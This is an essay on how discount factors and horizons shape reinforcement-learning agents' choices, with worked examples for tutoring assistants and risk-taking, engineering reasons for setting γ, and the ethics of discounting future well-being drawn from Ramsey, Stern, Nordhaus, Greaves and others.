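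Grietzer accepts the mathematics but replies that the resulting utility function looks unnatural. He uses "consequentialist" more narrowly, for an agent that evaluates means and outcomes separately and usually decides by the outcomes. For such an agent, changing only its own act and holding everything else fixed hardly changes a history's value, but under the function that represents the honest agent, it can change the value greatly.

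The critic's construction works for every agent, so we can't use it to predict how any particular one will behave. It doesn't help a designer either, because the designer has to know the right policy before writing down the function. Even then, the function would be a poor way to teach an agent. It scores a history with one small lapse and a life of crime equally, at 0, and it offers no guidance in situations that the policy doesn't cover.

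A utility function that represents one agent's honesty may not make another agent honest. Suppose robot A never lies, and a designer represents this with a utility function that is high when robot A never lies. If robot B maximises the same function, it will try to keep robot A honest, and it will lie to robot A whenever that helps.

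## How the discount factor and the horizon change behaviour

Two agents can maximise the same Φ in the same world and still behave differently, because one gives more weight to the future. Whether an assistant teaches someone or does her work for her can depend on that weight, as can whether it takes a gamble whose losses would fall on somebody else.

### Answering or teaching

Suppose a tutoring assistant can help a student in two ways. If it answers her questions, she gets her homework done and Φ is 1 at every step. If it teaches her to solve the problems herself, she struggles at first, so Φ is 0 for ten steps and then 2 at every step afterwards. With an infinite horizon, the two returns are

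$$V_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{teach}} = \frac{2\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

Teaching is worth more than answering when $\gamma^{10}$ exceeds 1/2, which requires γ to be above about 0.933. At γ = 0.9, answering is worth 10 and teaching about 7, while at γ = 0.95, answering is worth 20 and teaching about 24.

Without discounting, over a horizon of $T$ steps, answering has a return of $T$ and teaching has a return of $2(T-10)$, so teaching has the higher return when $T$ exceeds 20. If teaching takes longer to produce reward, the thresholds for the horizon and the discount factor both rise.

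| Steps before teaching pays | γ must exceed | Effective horizon at that γ | T must exceed, if undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 145 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 1,443 | 2,000 |

A discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards, while a finite horizon excludes any reward beyond it. If the reward for teaching arrives after 100 steps and the horizon is also 100 steps, no reward could be large enough to make the assistant teach rather than answer. With an infinite horizon and γ = 0.933, it would teach if the later reward were more than about a thousand times the reward for answering.

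Combining a discount factor with a finite horizon makes the agent more short-sighted than using either alone. With the ten-step delay, the assistant teaches if $T$ is 30 and there is no discounting, or if γ is 0.94 and the horizon is infinite. But if $T$ is 30 and γ is 0.94, answering is worth 14.1 and teaching 12.7, so it answers.

Φ is twice as high for an independent student throughout this example, and an assistant that only ever gives answers does so entirely because of the choice of γ or $T$. Someone watching it might wrongly conclude that its designer put no value on independence.

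### When the choice switches twice

As γ rises, the tutor switches once, from answering to teaching. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) includes an example where the agent switches back. In the paper's "hazard fork", the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, while the right branch gives 0, 50 and −50 on successive steps, worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. In its "trap-jackpot fork", the left branch again gives 10 at once, and the right branch gives 200 four steps later, worth $200\gamma^4$.

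| γ | Hazard fork: value of right | Choice | Trap-jackpot fork: value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | Left | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.4 | 12.0 | Right | 5.1 | Left |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | Right | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10.5 | Right | 48.0 | Right |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | Left | 81.9 | Right |
| 1.0 | 0 | Left | 200 | Right |

At the trap-jackpot fork, the agent switches to the right branch once γ passes about 0.473. Samiei and colleagues give 0.5, but the right branch is already better at that point under their own values. At the hazard fork, the agent prefers the right branch only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. A very short-sighted agent takes the 10 on the left because it gives little weight to anything later. A moderately patient agent goes right for the 50 because it discounts the loss that follows enough to accept it. A very patient agent gives that loss enough weight to go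 left again.

We can see how often a choice could switch as γ changes by subtracting one plan's rewards from the other's, step by step. For the hazard fork this gives −10, 50, −50, which changes sign twice. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive values of γ at which the plans tie is at most the number of sign changes. Teaching minus answering gives −1 ten times and then +1 for ever, so the tutor has only one threshold. The same is true whenever one plan gives lower rewards than the other at first and higher rewards later. But suppose a tutor could drill a student so hard that she does brilliantly in her exam and then gives up the subject. Making that tutor slightly more patient might lead it to choose the drilling.

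### After the last step

With a finite horizon, any harm after the last step is left out of the sum. Suppose that on the last day of a course the tutor can write the student's final essay for her. This raises Φ from 1 to 3 that day but leaves her 20 points worse off next term. If the sum stops when the course ends, the tutor writes the essay.

The end of the course affects earlier choices too. Once 20 or fewer steps remain, a tutor that maximises the undiscounted sum won't start a ten-step lesson, so a student who arrives that late gets only answers.

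The usual repair is to add a terminal value, $V(s_T)$, which stands for everything that happens after the sum stops:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)\right]$$

In a 12-step course, teaching a student earns 4 points and answering earns 12. Suppose the student then works for another 30 steps, at 2 points a step if she has learned to solve the problems and 1 if she hasn't. Those later steps are worth 60 points after teaching and 30 after answering. Adding these as terminal values brings the totals to 64 for teaching and 42 for answering. If the terminal value $V$ of each final state equals the best return available from that state onwards, an agent with a short horizon acts exactly as it would with the longer one.

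$V$ is hard to know. If a designer uses the student's exam mark as the terminal value, the tutor has a reason to teach only what the exam covers. The reward for changes in flourishing implicitly included a terminal value, since it treated a woman's last condition as permanent even when she was about to die.

### Short horizons and risky choices

An agent's own actions can end the sum early. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an AI assistant talking to someone with limited patience. Each reply adds to or subtracts from the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the conversation ends if this falls to zero. So the assistant can't lose more satisfaction than remains, however badly a reply turns out.

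| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average the assistant counts on the last step, with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

When the assistant has 10 points left, a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both lower its score by 10. The very detailed answer then looks best because it goes wrong half as often as the moderate one, even though the person still suffers the whole loss of 100 when it does go wrong.

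When Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed the best policy for different horizons, it stopped making the risky choice when $T$ rose from 100 to 200 steps. A rough calculation shows why. An assistant with 10 points left can reach 20 by asking for detail ten times, with no risk, or by giving one successful detailed answer. The safe route takes nine extra steps, so the assistant forgoes about 63 points if it could otherwise earn 7 points a step. The risky route has a 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation and losing about $7T$ points, an expected loss of $0.35T$. The safe route therefore loses less when $T$ is above about 180.

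A heavier penalty for the worst outcome does nothing here, because the assistant never counts a loss of more than its remaining 10 points. A higher reward for satisfaction doesn't separate the moderate answer from the dangerous one either, since both can satisfy the person. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can rule out a harmful outcome by raising the reward for a safe action's results, provided that the safe and harmful actions have no results in common. Here that means rewarding the assistant more for a neutral response, which only asking for detail produces. A longer horizon also makes the assistant careful, because it has more to lose when the conversation ends, but that motive has its own dangers.

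They also gave five language models of the time a similar problem. The player starts with one dollar and chooses at each round between a coin that pays one dollar for certain and a coin that wins or loses ten dollars with equal probability. Running out of money ends the game. Over three rounds, starting with the risky coin gives an expected final wealth of \$6.88, against \$6.50 for starting with the safe one. Three reasoning models chose the risky coin when the game lasted three rounds and the safe one when it lasted ten, while two models without extended reasoning chose the safe coin in both cases. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models also chose the safe coin in the three-round game.

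Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and one transcript gives another reason for caution. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly capped its losses at the money it had. In the ten-round game, it counted a full ten-dollar loss on the last round even when it had less than ten dollars. This error, as well as the longer horizon, may have contributed to its change of choice.

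### Horizons that move with the agent

A horizon of 20 steps can mean that the sum stops on a fixed date or that the agent always looks 20 steps ahead. With a moving horizon, the agent can keep changing its plan.

An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to carry out its earlier plan when it has learned nothing new. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows how badly an inconsistent agent can do. For example, a robot is arranging a family reunion that gets slightly better with each month of preparation. It can hold the reunion in the first month for a reward of 1/2, in the second for 2/3, in the third for 3/4, and so on.

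If the robot counts only rewards from this month and the next, then in the first month it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next month and decides to wait, planning to hold the reunion in the second month. When the second month comes, the third is within its horizon, and it waits again because 3/4 is more than 2/3. It does the same every month, so the family never meets and the robot's total reward is zero.

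A robot that discounts geometrically, multiplying by the same γ for each month of delay, does hold the reunion. In month $n$ it waits only if

$$\gamma\,\frac{n+1}{n+2} > \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent stops waiting in the third month and collects 3/4. With γ = 0.999, it waits until the thirty-first month and collects about 0.97. In both cases, it stops in the month it would have chosen at the start.

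Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as those dates approach. Suppose the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, $k$, and call it $w(k)$. The weight of one date relative to the date before it is $w(k+1)/w(k)$ when the earlier date is $k$ steps away, and $w(1)/w(0)$ when it arrives. Consistency requires these ratios to be equal for every $k$, so each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, $\gamma$, and $w(k) = \gamma^k w(0)$. Geometric discounting is therefore the only consistent scheme in which weight depends only on delay, as the economist Robert Strotz had shown for continuous time in 1955.

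A fixed end date is also consistent, because its weights depend on the date and not on the delay. Step 20 is the last step whether the agent is at step 1 or step 19. The tutor that stops teaching near the end of a course planned to do so from the beginning.

### Always about to start

People often discount in a way that makes them change their minds. Many prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, yet 30 days later they would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $k$ steps away the weight $1/(1+\kappa k)$, can produce this reversal. If κ is 0.2 per day, the \$100 and the \$110 are worth 14.3 and 15.3 from 30 days away, so the person plans to wait. When the day comes they are worth 100 and 91.7, so she takes the \$100. Someone who discounts geometrically would make the same choice both times, preferring the \$110 if her daily γ is above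 about 0.909.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several kinds of discounting on a simulated agent that knew its world perfectly. At any step the agent could take an immediate reward of 4, or it could take a different action six times in a row and receive 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward gives 792 points, since the run begins with no reward, and always working towards the large one gives 33,000.

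The geometric agents never departed from their plans. With γ at 0.4 or below they always took the small reward, and at 0.6 or above they always worked towards the large one. At 0.5 they wavered between the two rewards, probably because their values were nearly equal and the planning program could only estimate them.

At every step, one hyperbolic agent (κ = 1.8) planned to take the reward of 4 now and then set off for the reward of 1,000. The agent, which Lamont and colleagues describe as "eternally procrastinating", never set off and finished with the same 792 points as an agent that values only the small reward.

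The behaviour is possible in theory, but the details of this experiment don't fit the printed formula. A larger κ should make an agent less patient, yet Lamont and colleagues report that agents became far-sighted above 1.8. Under the formula, setting off at once is worth about 100 at κ = 1.8, while taking the 4 first is worth 89, so that agent shouldn't have delayed. The formula does produce procrastination at κ = 20, because setting off at once is worth 1,000/101, or about 9.9, while taking the 4 and setting off at the next step is worth 4 + 1,000/121, or about 12.3. The agent faces the same comparison at every later step.

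They also tried a consistent discounting scheme that isn't geometric, in which the weight on a reward depends on the agent's age when the reward arrives. This agent took small rewards for about the first 100 steps, then a mix of small and large ones, and eventually worked only towards large ones. It finished with 15,412 points and never departed from a plan, so an agent can grow more patient with age without being inconsistent.

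An agent can be consistent and still choose badly, as the geometric agent with γ = 0.4 did when it consistently gave up 33,000 points for 792. But inconsistency is especially dangerous when the reward comes from something people can always put off, such as learning a language or repairing a friendship. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have moving horizons. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this rarely causes them serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless waiting. They add that an agent that knows it will become short-sighted may do better by accepting a loss now to commit itself to a plan.

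### The γ in the training code

Engineers mostly choose the discount factor γ to make learning work, though a designer may think of it as a statement of how much the future matters. Engineers have three main reasons for setting it below 1.

First, a discount factor γ closer to 1 can slow convergence. Many algorithms repeatedly re-estimate the value of each state from the estimated value of the next one. In the simplest case, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting that error to 1 per cent of its starting value then takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At γ = 1, this bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

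The second reason is variance. If chance adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward, the standard deviation of the infinite discounted sum is $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. That is about 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 22 at γ = 0.999, so a patient agent needs far more experience to tell whether a policy is good or has just been lucky.

Engineers may also discount future rewards because they distrust the agent's predictions. If each further step carries a 1 per cent chance that the agent's model of the world has gone wrong, a prediction 100 steps ahead has a 37 per cent chance of being sound. A discount factor (γ) of 0.99 weights rewards at that distance by the same 37 per cent. But lowering γ doesn't always help. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to adjust γ when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, but simply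 lowering it in two existing algorithms made them steadily worse.

These reasons apply even when nobody thinks later rewards matter less. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with a lower γ, even if the objective includes no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes short-sighted behaviour when γ is too low and unstable learning when it is too high.

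The horizon used in training can be much shorter than the horizon of the real goal. According to *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021), engineers commonly train simulated robots with γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and then score them on their total undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) puts the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away at about 0.00004 when γ = 0.99. But lower discount factors improved final performance on every task in that study, so engineers can't fix the mismatch just by raising γ.

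Samiei and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where an agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 rewards. They judged the agent mainly on its undiscounted total reward, but the best training values of γ had effective horizons of only 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and 32 when they were more scattered. In a task with a large, time-limited reward, the best effective horizon was 128 steps. They therefore built an agent that learns with several discount factors at once and adjusts how much it relies on each. This makes sense if γ is a tool for collecting reward, but the agent shouldn't be free to adjust γ to improve its score if γ expresses a moral judgement about the future.

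Some programs use γ inconsistently. Actor-critic methods have one part that chooses actions, the actor, and another that estimates future rewards, the critic. In theory, a program that maximises a discounted sum should also multiply the actor's update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. At γ = 0.99, this would give step 500 less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first step. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, observe that practitioners usually omit this factor but keep the critic's discount. They suggest that if the real goal is an undiscounted total, the critic's γ is best understood as a compromise between bias, variance and how easily a network can represent the estimates.

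Such a compromise can change which policy scores higher for the tutoring assistant. Suppose the course lasts 1,000 steps, and the designer cares equally about all of them. Answering earns 1 point per step, while teaching earns nothing for the first 100 steps and 2 points per step after that. Teaching is then worth 1,800 points and answering 1,000. If an engineer trains the assistant to maximise a sum discounted at the common setting of 0.99, the reward of 2 has a weight of 0.37 when it begins. Answering then scores higher, although nobody decided that the student's independence should matter less because it comes later.

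### Language models

Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, but language models are an exception. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for them set γ to 1. A response has a limited length, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting, and the model often receives only one reward, at the end.

This doesn't make the models far-sighted, because if an episode ends with the response, what happens to the user afterwards counts only if the grader takes it into account. The grade then has to serve as the terminal value.

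When the only reward comes at the end, a γ below 1 shrinks it with every extra step. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used a γ slightly below 1 to shorten models' reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering their accuracy. But if γ is too low, the model may learn to guess quickly. Suppose one method is right 90 per cent of the time and another is always right but takes ten more steps. The slower method has the higher expected discounted reward only when $\gamma^{10}$ exceeds 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9895.

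Other experiments have found the same impatience. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), lowering γ on the reward for correct answers made a model quickly abandon approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to a solution. In *ProCredit* (2026), Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained models to carry out tasks across several applications, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. With γ set to 0.95 instead of 1, the models made shorter attempts but solved fewer of the hard tasks, and models of all three sizes did better without discounting. At 0.95, the first turn of a 30-turn task gets less than a quarter as much credit for final success as the last turn.

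The study of long reasoning also used separate discount factors for separate rewards, with a lower one for the repetition penalty than for correctness. Doing the same with the parts of Φ can make an agent time-inconsistent. Suppose pleasure has γ = 0.9 and health has γ = 0.99, and the agent must choose between 2 points of pleasure and 1 point of health for a person on the same day. Thirty steps beforehand, the pleasure is worth 0.08 and the health 0.74, so the agent plans for health, but on the day itself, when neither is discounted, it chooses pleasure.

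Ayoub and colleagues also prove that, for any task with a finite horizon and a finite set of policies, the best policies stop changing once the discount factor rises above some threshold below 1. These policies are also best without discounting. An engineer who keeps the discount factor above the threshold can therefore discount without changing what the agent ends up doing, which might seem to remove the conflict between training and values.

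But the threshold depends on the task, and in the tutoring example it moves closer to 1 as the benefits take longer to arrive. Even at γ = 0.9999, the assistant won't teach if the benefits take more than about 6,931 steps, which is less than five days for an assistant that acts once a minute.

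## Which discount rate a moral objective should have

Engineers may lower γ just to stabilise training, but a designer who wants γ to express a moral judgement has to decide whether a good counts for less because it comes later, and if so by how much. Economists have argued about this for about a century, because a government needs an answer before it can compare the cost of a sea wall today with the floods it will prevent in a hundred years.

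### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually work with a yearly rate, $r$, instead of a factor. A rate of 1 per cent corresponds to a yearly γ of about 0.99. The standard formula takes its name from the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

- $\delta$ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the part of the discount that applies only because a good comes later.
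- $g$ is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- $\eta$ (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At η = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from an extra pound. At η = 2, she gets a quarter as much.

A small investment does more good than spending the money now if its yearly return is higher than $r$. The term ηg matters because growth compounds. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today. An extra pound will then do them about a seventh as much good as it would do people today if η = 1, and about a fiftieth as much if η = 2.

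The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus famously disagreed about cutting emissions. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, traces their dispute almost entirely to the different numbers they put into this formula.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of £100 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £25 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 76p |

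Three quarters of the gap between their rates comes from ηg, and that part of the dispute doesn't apply to an agent whose reward is already in units of flourishing. Greaves explains why in *Discounting future health*, using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. Health economists traditionally set the scale by asking people which trade-offs they would accept, so each QALY represents roughly the same amount of well-being. Someone with a full larder gets less from another sack of rice than someone who is starving, but she doesn't get less from another QALY. Likewise, if a point of Φ always means the same amount of flourishing, the designer has already allowed for diminishing returns when converting rice and money into points, so including ηg in γ would count them twice.

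If Φ includes savings in pounds, that part still needs the correction. Prioritarians, who think a gain in well-being matters less when it goes to someone better off, might also want a growth term if future people will flourish more. But they can build that into Φ by rewarding gains less at higher levels of well-being. If the future turns out worse than the present, its gains will get more weight, whereas a fixed γ would still give them less.

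Without the growth term, a discount factor γ below 1 can represent only pure time preference or the chance that the later good never arrives.

### The case against pure time preference

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that the date of a benefit makes no difference to its value. Ramsey agreed, although the rule named after him has a term for pure time preference. He thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments and blamed the practice on weak imagination. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the sufferer and her circumstances are the same, it's hard to see why the value of the cure should depend on the year.

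At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in 100 years has a weight of about 0.37, and one that arrives in 500 years about 0.007. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* lists accidental deaths from escaped radiation among the harms we may impose on our successors. An agent that used this rate to choose where to bury nuclear waste would treat 150 deaths 500 years from now as slightly less bad than one death now.

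The economist Tyler Cowen argued that pure time preference also conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In Greaves's version of the argument, Sarah's life would contain 80 points of well-being if she lived now or 90 if she lived a century later, and nobody else is affected. The later life is better for her, but discounting at 1 per cent a year reduces its 90 points to 33, so the earlier life ranks higher.

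Discounting has odd implications for the past as well. If a death matters 1 per cent less for each year later it happens, a death 500 years ago was about 150 times as bad as one today. Someone who discounts only the future avoids this, but can foresee regretting some of her choices. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts his future pleasure by 60 per cent a day but doesn't discount the past. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday, because the one is worth 0.4 to him and the two are worth 0.32. On Wednesday he wishes he had chosen the two.

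The formula for maximising flourishing never adds up past rewards, so an agent that follows it can't have Ben's regret, although the people it acts for can.

### Special ties to the near

Kenneth Arrow, who defended discounting, thought that morality allows us to favour people close to us. One philosopher quoted in the survey by Nesje and colleagues, discussed below, thinks morality sometimes requires this. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen uses this kind of partiality to defend pure time preference, appealing to reasons that depend on who is acting, such as a parent's reason to save her own child first. Mogensen suggests that most moral philosophers favour a rate of zero because they have neglected such reasons.

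Partiality of this kind may be justified, but a constant γ is a poor way to express it. Nobody alive today has closer ties to people 500 years from now than to people 600 years from now, yet a rate of 1 per cent gives the earlier group 2.7 times the weight of the later one. Greaves suggests that anyone who wants to encode partiality should use a rate that falls with distance in time.

A discount factor also weights welfare by when it occurs, so it is a poor way to represent our ties to particular people. A father doesn't care less about his daughter's health at sixty than about her health at twenty. Greaves points out that most preventive medicine helps people who are already alive, so partiality towards them gives no reason to discount its later benefits. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) takes the argument further. With a pure time preference of 3 per cent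 and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, even though all three generations may be alive at the same time.

Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that under standard assumptions, choosing a discount rate for future generations is equivalent to choosing how much weight to give each age group. Caring more about the future then means caring less about the elderly. So a designer who sets δ to zero also takes a position on how much weight the elderly should get, and should be prepared to defend it.

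Whether partiality is appropriate depends on the agent's job. Greaves finds it plausible for private individuals but doubts that it suits public decision-makers, who may have as much responsibility to the unborn people they affect as to anyone alive. A robot that looks after one family can reasonably favour that family. Partiality is harder to justify in a program that allocates a national health budget, although the people who paid into the budget arguably have a stronger claim on it.

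### Excessive sacrifice

Arrow also calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate of pure time preference would require people to save about two thirds of their income for later generations. A simple economy shows where such a figure can come from. Suppose capital earns a fixed return $\rho$ and people save a share $s$ of their income, so that consumption grows at the rate $g = s\rho$. Saving is at its best level when the return equals the Ramsey rate, which gives

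$$s = \frac{\rho - \delta}{\eta\rho}$$

If the return is 5 per cent and η is 1.5, people should save 67 per cent of their income with no pure time preference (δ = 0), and still 53 per cent at δ = 1 per cent. Raising η to 3 while keeping δ at 0 lowers the figure to 33 per cent. Much of the excessive sacrifice therefore comes from assuming that rich people still gain a lot from extra consumption. Several economists have replied to Arrow by raising η instead of δ.

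The sacrifice is hard to accept because its benefits go to people who will be richer than those who make it. An agent that scores flourishing correctly is partly protected against demanding such sacrifices, because extra wealth adds little to Φ for someone who already has plenty. But a present sacrifice that slightly benefits every later generation could still produce a higher total.

Cowen and Parfit gave a different reply, that valuing future well-being as much as present well-being doesn't commit anyone to maximising the total. A mother can agree that a stranger's child matters as much as her own and still spend her evenings with her own. This reply works for human morality, but an agent given the formula for maximising flourishing has to maximise the total. The designer therefore has to limit the sacrifice in some other way. Setting a minimum level of well-being for people alive now would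 do this more directly than lowering γ, and it wouldn't make a death in 2526 count for less than one in 2426.

### What the experts recommend

For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting. The 180 who gave a figure for δ chose 0 more often than any other value, but their median was 0.5 per cent and their mean was 1.1 per cent. About 38 per cent gave a figure between 0 and 0.1 per cent, and the highest figure was 8 per cent. Drupp and colleagues therefore reject a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero.

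Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. They identified 46 with relevant publications and heard from 29, many of whom were reluctant to reduce the issue to a few numbers. Only 14 gave a figure for δ, with a median of 0.075 per cent. The two professions hardly differed on the overall rate $r$, with a mean of 2.27 per cent in both. The philosophers had a lower median δ but a higher median η than the economists, and these differences largely cancelled out in a climate model.

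They don't cancel for an agent whose reward is in units of flourishing, because only δ applies.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075% | Philosophers' median δ | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 0.5% | Economists' median δ | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 1.1% | Economists' mean δ | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| 2% | Economists' median overall rate | 0.13 | 0.00004 |

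The worst mistake would be to set γ using the most widely supported overall discount rate, 2 per cent. That rate includes an allowance for growing wealth, which Φ already includes, so the allowance would be counted twice.

Even the figures for δ mix two reasons for discounting, that later people matter less and that there may not be any later people. One economist told Drupp and colleagues that pure time preference should reflect catastrophic risk, at "0.2% or so", which is a discount for the second reason only.

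### The chance that the future doesn't arrive

Stern's 0.1 per cent works the same way. He didn't think later well-being was less important, but he estimated a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something unrelated to climate policy would wipe out humanity. If $h$ is the yearly chance of such an event and $T$ is the year in which it happens, the expected total of flourishing up to that point is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Phi_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-h)^{t}\,\Phi_t$$

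The right-hand side is a discounted sum with γ = 1 − h, although every year that arrives counts fully.

The designer has to ask whose survival $h$ describes. Lattimore and Hutter mention a justification for geometric discounting that assumes the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. That may suit an agent that collects rewards for itself. But a care robot's breakdown doesn't end its patient's life, so if Φ stands for her flourishing, her years after the breakdown still count.

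Different goods also face different hazards, which a single γ can't distinguish. Greaves notes that a treatment may fail to deliver its benefit because the hospital closes or because a better cure makes it unnecessary. Neither is a reason to discount the later years of someone whose life the agent saves today, since a future cure can't help someone who has already died. Yet the usual method does discount those years, and at 5 per cent it counts the loss of 60 healthy years as a loss of only 19.

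A more serious problem arises when the agent can change the hazard. Suppose people gain one point of flourishing a year for as long as humanity survives. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the expected total is 1,000 points. Halving the hazard raises the total to 2,000, so a programme that does this is worth a loss of 10 points. But suppose the designer accounts for the hazard only by fixing γ at 0.999, and leaves extinction out of the agent's model. The agent would then reject the programme, because it would count the 10 points lost and no benefit. It would also accept an experiment that brings 10 points and doubles the hazard, even though doubling the hazard lowers the expected total by 500.

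Putting the hazard in the model solves this, because the weight on year $t$ becomes the probability of surviving every earlier year, given what the agent does. The designer must then remove the hazard from γ. If a hazard of 0.1 per cent appears in both places, a good 500 years away gets a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.61, and the calculated gain from halving the hazard is about 167 points instead of 1,000.

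Nobody knows the true hazard, and this uncertainty changes how the weights should fall over time. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 per cent a year. The chance of surviving to a given year is then the average of the chances under the two rates.

| Years ahead | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 2% | Average | Constant yearly rate with the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.05% |
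| 100 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.65% |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.00004 | 0.30 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.18 | 0.17% |

The discount rate falls towards the lower hazard because, if humanity is still here in 500 years, the hazard was almost certainly the low one. An agent that used the average hazard of 1.05 per cent throughout would give year 500 a weight of about 0.005, roughly a sixtieth of what it should be.

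The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion for uncertain discount rates in general by averaging the possible discount factors. Greaves reports that Weitzman gave no fundamental justification for this step, and that Christian Gollier got a rising rate by averaging future values instead. For a hazard, averaging the discount factors needs no special justification, because the average is the probability of surviving to the year in question.

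A falling discount rate needn't make the agent inconsistent. If the agent has survived 100 years, it should raise its probability for the low hazard from 50 to about 87 per cent, which keeps the relative weights of later years the same as in its original plan. It would become inconsistent only if it returned to even odds each day, as it would if its weights depended on delay and ignored what it had learned.

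### What happens at γ = 1

If pure time preference is zero and the model includes the hazards, γ should be 1, but the infinite sum of rewards may then diverge. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives its agent a finite lifetime mainly because the agent's best behaviour might not converge as the lifetime grows. Lattimore and Hutter allow undiscounted rewards only in worlds where the expected value of the remaining rewards shrinks towards zero. This condition excludes a world in which people flourish at a steady level for ever.

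The agent could maximise its average reward per step over the long run. This average stays finite, but no finite period affects it, however bad. A century at −100 points a year followed by 5 points a year for ever has the same long-run average as 5 points a year from the start.

Overtaking is more discriminating. It compares running totals and ranks one stream above another if its total is ahead from some point onwards. It therefore favours the stream without the bad century, which is always at least 10,000 points ahead once the century is over. But some streams never settle into an order. Compare 2, 2, 2, 2, … with 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

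| Steps so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 2, 2, 2, … | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Total of 3, 0, 4, 0, … | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |

The lead changes hands at every step, so overtaking gives no ranking.

The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that when there are finitely many states and actions, some policy is best for every γ from a threshold up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. This criterion favours the second stream in the example above, because that stream has a slightly higher discounted sum at every γ below 1. It also rejects the bad century when nothing is gained by it.

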